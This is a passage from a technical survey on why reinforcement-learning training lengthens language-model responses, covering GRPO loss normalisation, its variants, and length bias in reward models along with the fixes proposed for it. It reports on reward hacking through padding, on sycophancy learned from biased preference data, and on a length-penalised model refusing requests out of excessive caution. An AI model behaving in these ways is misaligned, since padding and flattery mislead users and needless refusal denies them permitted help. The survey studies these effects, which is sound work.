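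Dividing by the standard deviation causes a separate bias, which gives very easy and very hard questions extra weight. In a group of ten responses with one correct answer, the standard deviation is 0.3, so GRPO multiplies the differences from the mean by 3.3. With five correct answers, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the multiplier is 2.

Liu and colleagues also checked five popular open-source implementations of PPO: trl, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. All five divided the loss by response length, although PPO's published objective does not. The practice predates GRPO, and the researchers suspect that it came from pretraining, where developers pack text into blocks of fixed length, so averaging over a block means dividing by a constant. Responses in reinforcement learning vary in length, so the same calculation introduces a bias. Several teams had seen responses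 grow under PPO, which seemed to rule out GRPO's formula as the cause, but two of those teams used code with the same division.

To test the correction, Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on competition maths questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Under both formulas, responses grew longer as the reward rose. When the reward began to rise more slowly, GRPO's responses kept growing, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five maths benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, with no loss of reasoning performance. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had received extra pretraining on mathematics, accuracy and length also rose together under GRPO, and Dr. GRPO again limited the increase in length.

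This is good evidence that the original formula lengthens wrong answers. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the length divisor, because Dr. GRPO also removes the standard deviation, which changes how much hard questions count. Hard questions tend to get long responses, so that change could affect length too.

Removing the length divisor makes the gradient noisier. *VL Norm* (2025), an analysis of loss aggregation, finds that the variance of a response's undivided gradient grows linearly with the response's length, so a few very long responses can make an update noisy. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO as a tradeoff that reduces bias but increases gradient variance.

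### The objection of Fatemi and colleagues

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, agree that wrong answers push length up and correct answers push it down, but reject the explanation. They point out that a longer response has more token terms to sum, so it increases the numerator as well as the denominator. At the start of an update, a response with an advantage of −1 contributes −1 to the group's average whether it has 100 tokens or 1,000.

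The objection is correct about the value of the loss, so it is wrong to claim that long wrong answers have a smaller loss under GRPO. But training follows the gradient, in which each token of the 1,000-token response has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 100-token response, so the argument about weight per token still holds.

Fatemi and colleagues offer three theorems of their own. The first concerns PPO, which spreads the final reward backwards over the tokens. A parameter $\lambda$, usually 0.95, sets how quickly the credit fades, so the token $k$ places before the end receives $\lambda^k$ times as much as the last one. Let $R$ be the final reward minus the value model's prediction, and $T$ the number of tokens. If the value model's predictions change little from token to token, the average loss is roughly

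$$L \approx -\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.95, the credits add up to about $20R$ for any response of more than about 100 tokens. The loss divides this sum by the response length, so longer wrong answers have a lower loss. For $R$ = −1, the loss is about 0.2 at 100 tokens and 0.02 at 1,000. For correct answers the sign reverses, so shorter answers have a lower loss. With $\lambda$ at 1, the credit does not fade and the main term no longer depends on length, but errors in the value model's predictions add up over the response.

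The theorem assumes that the code averages the loss over the response's tokens, as Liu and colleagues found in the five PPO implementations. Without this averaging, the loss would be about 20 for both wrong answers. The result therefore depends on dividing by the number of tokens, which Fatemi and colleagues had called a misleading explanation for GRPO.

Their second theorem shows that, in GRPO, making a response's end token less likely reduces the loss when the advantage is negative, and making it more likely reduces the loss when the advantage is positive. A model that is less likely to stop writes longer responses. But a negative advantage also lowers the probability of every other token in the response, including those generated earlier instead of the end token, and the theorem does not establish which effect is larger. It also holds for any positive divisor, so it cannot explain why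 GRPO and Dr. GRPO produce different lengths.

The third theorem compares two correct responses that have the same advantage but different lengths. Other things being equal, the first token of the shorter response gets a larger gradient, by a factor that depends on the ratio of the two lengths. The ratio appears because the loss is divided by response length. For correct answers, Fatemi and colleagues therefore arrive at the same mechanism as Liu and colleagues, through a longer argument.

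They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every response received a reward of −0.5, yet responses grew longer while the loss fell. Because no response was ever correct, rewards for successful longer reasoning cannot have driven this growth. The falling loss does not prove that the optimiser caused it, however, because by the first theorem the loss falls whenever wrong answers get longer, whatever the reason.

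GRPO behaved differently on four olympiad problems of this kind. Its advantages were all zero, and responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because only the KL penalty still influenced training. On problems that the model solved occasionally, with initial success rates averaging between 16% and 37.5%, both algorithms shortened responses as accuracy improved. The difficulty of the training problems can therefore affect whether responses get longer or shorter.

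### Five formulas compared

Later methods changed the divisor in other ways. DAPO, short for Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization, adds up the token terms of all responses and divides by the total number of tokens. (It also has a penalty for overlong responses, but that belongs to the reward.) In the formula as Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, restate it, the total covers one group:

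$$J_{\text{DAPO}}=\frac{S_1+\dots+S_G}{|o_1|+\dots+|o_G|}$$

where $S_i$ is again the sum of the token terms of response $i$. Every token in the group now has the same weight apart from the sign and size of its advantage.

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) replaces the separate probability ratio of each token with one ratio for the whole response:

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi(o_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i)}\right)^{1/|o_i|}$$

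Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that sampled the response. The root keeps the ratio on a similar scale for short and long responses. It also brings back the division by length, because the gradient of $s_i$ contains the factor $1/|o_i|$. GSPO was designed to make training more stable for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and have token-level ratios that fluctuate strongly.

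*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduces LUSPO, which keeps GSPO's ratio but cancels this factor by multiplying each response's loss term by the response's length.

| Method | What it divides the token terms by | Which lengths the formula favours |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Each response's length | Shorter correct answers, longer wrong ones |
| Dr. GRPO | A constant | Neither |
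| DAPO | All tokens in the group or batch | Neither within a group, but groups with long responses get less weight per token |
| GSPO | Each response's length, through the root in the ratio | As GRPO, but the pull towards short correct answers can dominate |
| LUSPO | The number of responses only, since multiplying by length cancels GSPO's division | Neither |

Developers who want both short and long responses have a practical reason to prefer DAPO's divisor, the total token count. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes a model that chooses between brief and long reasoning. With GRPO's formula, tokens in the long mode would receive weaker gradients, so the model would learn less from the mode it needs for the hardest problems. The researchers therefore used DAPO's divisor.

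DAPO's formula can create a different imbalance. Suppose a group contains two correct answers of 100 tokens each and two wrong answers of 1,000 tokens each. The wrong answers contain 2,000 of the 2,200 tokens, so they get 91% of the total weight, compared with half under GRPO. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) calls this a coupling of sign and length. GRPO's formula removes the coupling by giving every response equal total weight, but each token in a longer response then gets less weight. Dr. GRPO has the same coupling as DAPO within a group, since it also gives every token equal weight. The coupling is part of the true gradient of the expected reward, so it counts as a bias only if the aim is an even balance between correct and wrong answers rather than an accurate gradient.

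Nohara and colleagues compared GRPO's and DAPO's divisors without a length penalty. On the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, wrong answers became much longer than correct ones with GRPO, and training was unstable. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, GRPO trained stably. The researchers attribute the difference to how much lengths vary between responses to the same prompt. In the first ten steps, the standard deviation of length was 1.10 times the mean for the Qwen model and 0.45 times the mean for the distilled one. When all responses in a group have similar lengths, dividing by each response's length or by the total length makes little difference.

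### Why the effect is modest in GRPO and strong in GSPO

Liu, Yin and colleagues argue that the length bias matters little in a single GRPO step because correct and wrong answers contribute about equally to the gradient. This fits the four-response example, in which correct answers got shorter, wrong answers got longer and the average length did not change.

GSPO's clipping upsets the balance between correct and wrong answers. GSPO clips whole responses, whereas GRPO clips individual tokens, so many more tokens drop out of the update. The LUSPO experiments also set uneven limits on the ratio. A wrong answer dropped out once its ratio fell below 0.998, but a correct answer stayed in until its ratio exceeded 1.0025. More wrong answers than correct ones dropped out, so the correct answers dominated the update and pushed the model toward shorter responses.

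Suppose clipping halves the weight of both wrong answers in the earlier example. Once the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 100%, the overall average length falls from 550 tokens to about 545 in one update. Hundreds of such updates could shorten responses considerably. With a constant divisor, the average would stay at 550 even with the wrong answers at half weight, which is why LUSPO can fix the problem without changing the clipping.

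The experiments followed this pattern. Liu, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text, changing only the loss function between runs. Responses grew longer with GRPO, became much shorter with GSPO, and stayed stable in length with LUSPO. The average response lengths of two text-only models on validation problems were as follows.

| Model | GSPO | LUSPO |
|---|---|---|
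| Qwen2.5-7B | 2,611 tokens | 3,940 tokens |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,757 tokens | 11,014 tokens |

Models trained with LUSPO were also more accurate than those trained with GSPO. The smaller model's average accuracy on four maths benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 41.3%, and the larger model's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 59.2% to 76.3%. The longer responses may have helped, but LUSPO's formula also changed how much the models learned from long responses, so the gain may not have come from length itself.

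Dr. GRPO and LUSPO make essentially the same correction, but their effects on length are opposite. Models trained with Dr. GRPO write shorter responses than those trained with GRPO, mainly because their wrong answers are shorter, while models trained with LUSPO write longer responses than those trained with GSPO. Knowing that a formula contains a length bias is therefore not enough to predict whether removing it will lengthen or shorten the output.

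The training data can also affect response length more than the formula does. When the researchers added a set of harder maths problems to the image-based ones, the responses of the model trained with GSPO grew longer instead of shrinking sharply. The added problems required more elaborate reasoning, so longer responses were more likely to earn the reward.

### Training on only correct or only wrong answers

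If wrong answers drive the growth, a model that never trains on them should not lengthen its responses. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RL in Name Only?* with a simplified training method. It samples responses from the current model, sorts them into correct and wrong, and raises the probability of the correct ones, lowers that of the wrong ones, or does both. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target.

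Under both GRPO and training on correct and wrong answers together, the model's wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer, while its correct answers grew only slightly. When the model was trained only on correct answers, its correct and wrong answers stayed similar in length. Samineni and colleagues conclude that the growth comes mainly from wrong answers and from the way GRPO spreads the advantage over tokens.

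The experiment is better evidence for the role of wrong answers than for the role of the divisor, because it did not test GRPO without the division. The methods also reached different accuracies on the puzzle: 71.4% for GRPO, 65.9% for training on both kinds of answer and 53.6% for training on correct answers alone. As a model improves, the problems it still gets wrong are increasingly the hard ones, which tend to get longer responses, so this shift could explain some of the growth in the length of wrong answers.

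Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on either only correct or only wrong answers. They did this first with standard GRPO and then with Liu and colleagues' correction, which removes the length bias. They did not report response lengths for these runs, but they measured how much accuracy fell when they capped output at 8,192 tokens instead of 32,768, and this drop should be larger for a model that writes more.

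| Training | Loss on AIME 2024 | Loss on AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, wrong answers only | 5.26 points | 4.76 points |
| GRPO, correct answers only | 3.75 points | 2.41 points |
| Corrected, wrong answers only | 4.90 points | 4.24 points |
| Corrected, correct answers only | 3.70 points | 2.56 points |

With the standard formula, a cap on output length lowered AIME accuracy by 1.51 points more after training on wrong answers than after training on correct ones. The difference was 2.35 points on AMC, another school mathematics competition. With the correction, the differences fell to 1.20 and 1.68 points. Most of the gap remained, which suggests that learning from wrong answers makes a model depend on longer outputs for reasons other than the divisor. The evidence is indirect, since a model can also lose accuracy under a cap because its few longest responses happen to be the correct ones.

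In a smaller measurement, *R²PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared a GRPO checkpoint after 100 steps with a later one on the first 100 test problems of GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. Wrong answers grew from an average of 281 tokens to 295, as predicted, but correct answers stayed at about 212 instead of getting shorter. GRPO solved about 81% of the full test set, so the averages for wrong answers probably rest on about 20 responses, and one or two unusually long ones could account for the 14 extra tokens.

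The 70-token gap between correct and wrong answers at the earlier checkpoint is not evidence of a length bias either, because such gaps exist without GRPO. Fatemi and colleagues found that Phi-4, which they class as a non-reasoning model, averaged 529 tokens for correct answers and 1,107 for wrong ones on a 500-problem maths benchmark. Hard problems lead to longer responses and more errors. To detect the formula's effect, researchers need to track the gap during training and compare runs with different divisors.

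### How much of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's growth came from the formula

Liu and colleagues suspect that GRPO's loss formula caused part of the growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's response length. Samineni and colleagues argue that it is the main cause.

The strongest evidence that GRPO's loss formula is not the only cause of longer responses comes from Liu and colleagues' own experiment. Responses also grew along with the reward under Dr. GRPO, even though its formula does not favour long wrong answers. Nohara and colleagues likewise saw length rise steadily on a Qwen base model with DAPO's divisor. Something other than division by response length must have caused this growth. The obvious candidate, which DeepSeek's researchers gave as their explanation, is that longer reasoning more often reached the correct answer.

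There is equally good evidence that some of the growth in response length under GRPO is unnecessary. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, GRPO's responses kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. The corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removed much of the excess length from wrong answers without hurting accuracy. Their final recipe used Dr. GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model that reached 43.3% on AIME 2024, so good results evidently do not require GRPO's length bias.

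Experiments that shorten a trained model's responses support the same conclusion. Fatemi and colleagues gave their 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model further PPO training on just eight maths problems. Its average response length over four benchmarks fell from 6,848 tokens to 3,119. They report that average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%, but the whole gain came from a multiple-choice science benchmark, where accuracy rose from 40.6% to 53.1%. On the three maths benchmarks, accuracy fell by between 1.2 and 3.2 percentage points, so removing more than half of the tokens did only slight harm to the model's mathematics.

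The usefulness of the extra length also depends on the problem and on how one measures success. Nohara and colleagues trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that differed in how strongly the reward discouraged length. On AIME 2024, the best version was correct 24.7% of the time with responses of about 6,600 tokens, while the version without a length penalty was correct 19.5% of the time with responses of more than 12,000. On AIME 2025, which was harder for these models, accuracy kept rising with length.

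They also sampled many responses to each problem and checked whether the most common answer was correct. With longer reasoning, it was correct more often, even where the accuracy of single responses had levelled off or begun to fall. Individual responses also differed from the most common answer more often.

Some of the growth may be a side effect of training on other problems. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) tracked questions that a model answered correctly in every sample at the start of training. GRPO's advantages are zero for such groups, so these questions did not train the model to write more. Its responses to them still grew longer, though less than its responses to hard questions. These results fit a general change in writing style that starts with problems where longer reasoning helps, or where the formula favours it, and spreads to the rest. Supervised fine-tuning also lengthened responses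 to the easy questions, so GRPO's formula cannot be the only cause of such a shift.

GRPO does not always lengthen responses. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) reports that Gemma models wrote longer responses as training progressed, while Qwen models specialised in mathematics wrote shorter ones, apparently because training removed the repetitive text they produced at the start. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO shortened responses about audio recordings almost to zero length. A divisor that always moved length in the same direction could not produce both increases and decreases, so the starting model, the task and the reward must also matter.

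Much of the early growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's response length was probably useful, because length and accuracy rose together and similar growth occurs with other divisors. GRPO's loss formula probably added to the growth, especially in wrong answers and late in training. The share due to each can't be estimated from these studies, because none of them repeated DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training with a different divisor. Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO, but on models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, far smaller than DeepSeek-R1-Zero's base model, which has 685 billion.

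## Why learned reward models favour longer answers

A reward model trained on people's choices usually gives longer answers higher scores, and reinforcement learning then makes the policy write more. Most of the models in the experiments below wrote no chain of thought, so their response length is the length of the answer.

### How a small preference becomes a large one

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three sets of preference data. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions, Stack ranks answers to technical questions by upvotes, and RLCD consists of synthetic dialogues in which a language model was instructed to write better and worse replies. The longer response was preferred in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites similar estimates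 for two collections of human votes. Choosing the longer response matches about 57% of the labels in Chatbot Arena and 58% in PRISM.

A reward model learns from such pairs by minimising

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

where $r_w$ is the score of the preferred response, $r_l$ is the score of the other one, and $\sigma$ is the Bradley–Terry function that turns a score difference into a probability. Suppose the score has the form $r = q + b\,\ell$, where $\ell$ is the response's length, $b$ is the credit per token and $q$ stands for everything else. For one pair, the loss pushes $b$ in proportion to

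$$(1-p)(\ell_w-\ell_l)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the reward model currently gives to the rater's actual choice. Pairs with a longer preferred response push $b$ up, and pairs with a shorter one push it down. Pairs that the model already predicts confidently hardly count, because $1-p$ is small. If $q$ explained the raters' choices well, length would have little left to explain. When quality is hard to recognise, length does more of the work.

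A slight preference for longer responses can have a large effect once training optimises the score. A reward model whose only input was which response was longer would match WebGPT's 55.7% with a score gap of ln(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23. With a KL penalty, the theoretically optimal policy multiplies the starting odds between two responses by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the gap in their scores. At $\beta$ = 0.04, the value that Singhal and colleagues used, a gap of 0.23 multiplies the odds in favour of the longer response by about 300. Real training stops well short of that optimum, but it shifts the odds in the same direction.

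GRPO amplifies a slight length preference, just as it amplifies a tiny style bonus. Suppose four equally good answers have 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens, and the reward rises linearly with length at a slope of $b$. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34 no matter how small $b$ is, as long as it is positive.

The reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained relied on length far more than the data required. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. The WebGPT model predicted only 61.5% of held-out choices correctly, not much better than always picking the longer response. The researchers tracked individual training pairs over several passes through the data and found that the models' predictions stayed close to even on most of them. The confident predictions mostly favoured the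 longer response, even when they were wrong. This fits the loss formula, with the models learning about length from a few easy pairs and learning little from the rest.

### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues used these reward models to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models by PPO. Average response length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, they sorted responses into 20-token bands and measured the improvement within each band. Within bands, 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where responses had started close to the length limit.

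They then replaced the learned reward model with a formula that ignored content:

$$R = 1-\left|\frac{\ell}{L}-1\right|$$

The reward peaks at a target length $L$ of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Simulated annotators built from OpenAI models compared each trained policy with the supervised model it had started from.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
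| PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight samples, no PPO | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The simulated annotators may favour long answers, but that cannot fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the policy trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty prevented padding and repetition, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the learned reward models, which hardly beat a formula that ignores content, than against longer answers.

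Seven countermeasures gave mixed results. The table shows win rates against standard PPO, so 50% means equal quality, with average length in brackets. A dash marks runs in which training failed to raise the reward.

| Countermeasure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance the preference data by length | – | 57% (148) | 44% (82) |
| Add pairs with an off-topic response as the loser | 49% (139) | 58% (256) | 44% (112) |
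| Drop about half the data, chosen by the model's confidence | 44% (141) | 44% (244) | 50% (97) |
| Rescale the reward | 49% (128) | 46% (249) | 41% (82) |
| Triple the KL penalty | 45% (120) | 45% (250) | 43% (97) |
| Leave long outputs out of the updates | 48% (127) | – | – |
| Subtract a length penalty from the reward | – | – | 44% (72) |

Balancing the data so that longer and shorter responses were preferred equally often worked very well on Stack, where responses became shorter than before PPO and won more often. On WebGPT, it cut the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, almost chance. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, so a reward model can still favour longer answers after its training data is balanced.

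Singhal and colleagues found the opposite bias in a reward model trained on judgements of harmlessness. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO against it did not lengthen responses. They point out that a short reply, such as a refusal, is often harmless. A run that combines helpfulness and harmlessness models may therefore have two opposing length biases, and their relative influence can determine whether responses get longer or shorter.

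Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, but it also favours longer answers. In Singhal and colleagues' tests, it lengthened responses from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. The pairs still reflect the raters' preference for length. DPO's implicit reward is also a sum over tokens, and some researchers argue that this makes the reward depend on length, separately from the raters' preference.

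### Longer answers without more reasoning

The problem persists in newer models that reason before they answer. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, October 2025) describes training at the Chinese company Tencent that applied GRPO directly to the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models. The training data included about 304,000 mathematics and science problems with checkable answers and 36,000 prompts from ordinary conversations. A reward model built on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored each answer to the conversational prompts from −5 to 5.

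On these general prompts, the final answers kept getting longer without substantive reasoning to match. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's preference for long answers. The reward model scored only the answer, so extra text there could raise the reward directly, while extra reasoning could raise it only by improving the answer. The loss formula is an unlikely cause, because they divided the loss by the total number of tokens, as DAPO does.

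To remedy this, the researchers used two penalties. One begins when the answer is 512 tokens longer than the reasoning and reaches its maximum at 2,048, and the other applies to answers of more than 1,024 tokens. They report that length then increased more steadily. However, a model can avoid the first penalty either by shortening its answer or by padding its reasoning, so the resulting growth in reasoning length is not in itself evidence of better thinking.

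### Fitting the length effect and removing it

Developers can correct the reward model's length bias before reinforcement learning, instead of penalising length during it. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) first train an ordinary reward model, which has the bias. They then train a small second network to predict that model's score from response length alone. Finally, they train the reward model further to minimise the usual pairwise loss plus the absolute correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. Training alternates between the two networks, eight steps each, so that the small network's predictions continue to reflect the remaining bias.

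The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly. A constant deduction per token would therefore correct short responses too little or long ones too much.

The correction brought accuracy on the two kinds of test pair much closer together.

| Reward model | All pairs | Preferred response longer | Preferred response shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
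| Qwen2.5-7B, uncorrected | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, uncorrected | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, corrected | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but it was a poor measure of the bias. When the shorter response was better, the uncorrected Gemma model picked it less than half the time. Overall accuracy hid much of this weakness because the longer response was better in 58% of pairs.

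Zhao and colleagues then had the reward models label preference pairs for DPO. With the corrected Qwen model, average response length fell from 254 to 174 tokens, and the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts a judge's verdicts for differences in length, rose from 58.6% to 62.2%. With Gemma, length fell from 267 to 189 tokens and the win rate rose from 57.4% to 59.5%. Two corrections that assume a straight-line relation improved the win rate by at most 0.6 points. The experiments did not include reinforcement learning, but a later version added experiments with GRPO, which, according to Lamparth and colleagues, showed the same pattern.

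A fitted correction can also fail in a way that is not visible in the usual statistic. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a method by Huang and colleagues (2025) that fits a curve to a finished reward model's scores and subtracts it. They applied it to five reward models, each picking the best of 64 responses to a prompt. With all prompts pooled, the average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, it rose from 0.103 to 0.116, and for three of the models the correlation changed from positive to negative. On primary-school maths problems, one model's accuracy dropped from 71.5% to 67.9%.

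The pooled correlation combines differences between prompts with differences between responses to the same prompt. A request for an essay may attract longer and higher-scoring responses than a request for a date, which raises the pooled correlation even if length makes no difference to the score within either prompt. GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt, so a correction fitted to pooled data can remove a trend that never affected training and introduce one that does. A rival method, which removes a length-related direction from the reward model's internal activations, did better in the same test, raising the length-controlled win rate for four of the five models and lowering it for the fifth. Three of the paper's authors had helped develop that method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

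### Making the score independent of length

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use a causal definition, under which a reward model is free of length bias if changing only a response's length would not change its score. It is hard to produce a 50-token version of a 100-token response that is otherwise identical, so they enforce a weaker condition that follows from the definition, namely that scores should have the same distribution at every length.

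They sort responses into $M$ length bins and add a penalty to the pairwise loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

$P_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. Because it compares whole distributions, it can detect curved relations and differences in spread as well as in the average.

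One variant applies the penalty to all responses together, which removes part of the legitimate signal if good answers really are longer on average. The other applies it separately to preferred and rejected responses, so the preferred group can be longer and score higher as long as length does not affect scores within each group.

In their length experiments, Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO. Both variants generally achieved higher win rates than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty, and stronger regularisation made the reward model rank shorter responses higher. The paper reports these results only as plots of many runs with different settings, so the size of the gain is hard to judge.

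Their figures for flattery are clearer. They built training data in which the preferred response began with "Yes, you are right" 80% of the time. After PPO with an ordinary reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 sampled responses for 93% of test prompts. The penalty on all responses together cut this share to 63%, and the separate penalties cut it to 20%. But the separate penalties also lowered accuracy by up to 21 points in a test on film reviews, so removing an unwanted association can reduce performance on the task.

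### Whether correcting one bias creates another

Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one bias from a reward can redirect optimisation towards others, an effect they call reward bias substitution. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against an 8-billion-parameter reward model for 600 steps, with groups of four responses and a limit of 256 tokens. They subtracted $\lambda$ points per 100 tokens from each score, and trained four models at each $\lambda$ of 0, 4 and 8.

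| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 71% | 65% |

Without the length penalty, trivia accuracy and confidence stayed at the untrained model's level, so the penalty caused the damage, not reinforcement learning itself. The damage did not show up on the multiple-choice test. The researchers attribute it to the length penalty discouraging hedging while reward models give higher scores to confident wording. Earlier studies support the second part of this explanation, having found that reward models score an otherwise identical response higher if it states a higher confidence.

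The results fit this explanation only partly. Between the first and last columns, the gap between confidence and trivia accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, but 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. A heavy penalty may just have made the model worse at answering and slightly more confident. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model's scores depended more on confidence after the penalty, or whether the penalised models declined to answer more often. The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for trivia accuracy at the heaviest penalty runs from 29% to 52%. The changes in accuracy and confidence at $\lambda$ = 4 were not statistically clear.

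Most benchmarks score reward models on a fixed set of responses, so they can miss how a correction's effect depends on the starting policy. Lamparth and colleagues show this by constructing four cases with the same reward, correction and benchmark results but different starting policies. In one case the correction succeeds, in another it succeeds but shifts a second trait, and in the other two it lowers true quality, with or without such a shift. Removing the reward for length changes the average of the second trait by $-c/\beta$, where $c$ is the covariance between length and that trait in the starting policy's responses. Hedging, for example, declines along with length if longer responses tend to hedge more, but doesn't change if the two are uncorrelated. "Substitution" is therefore a stronger word than the mathematics requires, because the formula describes a side effect on traits correlated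 with length, not a fixed amount of pressure that must shift to another trait.

The proof establishes that benchmarks on fixed responses can miss such side effects, but not how often they happen. Lamparth and colleagues' survey of 30 published corrections does not establish this either. None of the corrections was published with enough measurements to rule out substitution, but that is not evidence that they caused harm. Five of the 30 showed quality falling in at least one setting, two of them only when the researchers re-tested them.

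The full claim therefore rests mainly on one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Lamparth and colleagues also advise developers who correct for length to measure accuracy, confidence and flattery in the trained model's own responses, and this advice needs much less support. Developers should measure refusals too, because Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Miao and colleagues (2025) in which a model trained with a length penalty began refusing requests out of excessive caution. That work gave examples but did not measure the change against an unpenalised model.

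### When longer answers are better

All of these corrections treat at least part of the association between length and reward as an error, but some of it is legitimate. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often value detail and sometimes ask for it, so the right correlation may not be zero. Bu and colleagues (2025), whose results Lamparth and colleagues summarise, found that two standard corrections more than doubled a reward model's failure rate on prompts for which annotators wanted the longer response. Their alternative keeps a separate score for length and learns to weight it according to the prompt. A GPT-4o judge preferred the resulting PPO-trained policy in 37% of comparisons and an uncorrected policy in 28%, and average length fell from 261 to 228 tokens. This was a single training run, but it suggests that a reward model can reward length where it helps without rewarding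 it everywhere.

Evaluation faces the same difficulty, since a language model acting as judge may also favour length. Length-controlled AlpacaEval, a benchmark by Dubois and colleagues (2024), fits a statistical model to the judge's verdicts. In simplified form, the probability that a response beats its rival is

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(a + b\,d)$$

where $d$ is the difference in length, $b$ is the effect of length on the verdict and $a$ is the advantage that remains. Setting $d$ to zero gives an estimate of the win rate at equal length. Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons, which corresponds to $a + b\,d$ = 0.41, and length accounts for 0.30 of that. The length-controlled win rate is then $\sigma(0.11)$, or about 53%. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the responses that the uncorrected Qwen reward model picked from groups of eight won 73.8% of comparisons before the adjustment and 68.3%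 after it.

The adjustment does not separate a judge's bias from a real benefit of length, because $b$ includes both. If longer answers win because they contain a necessary warning or a step that shorter answers omit, the adjustment removes credit for that too. It also leaves some influence of length. In one experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, a model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed.

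## Reward terms that penalise, target or encourage length

Reasoning models often write far more than a question needs. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that models such as DeepSeek-R1 use about 1,000 tokens to add 2 and 3, while a model without a reasoning phase needs about 10. Extra tokens use more computation and make users wait longer, so many developers factor length into the reward. Response lengths in this section include both the reasoning and the final answer.

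### The main formulas

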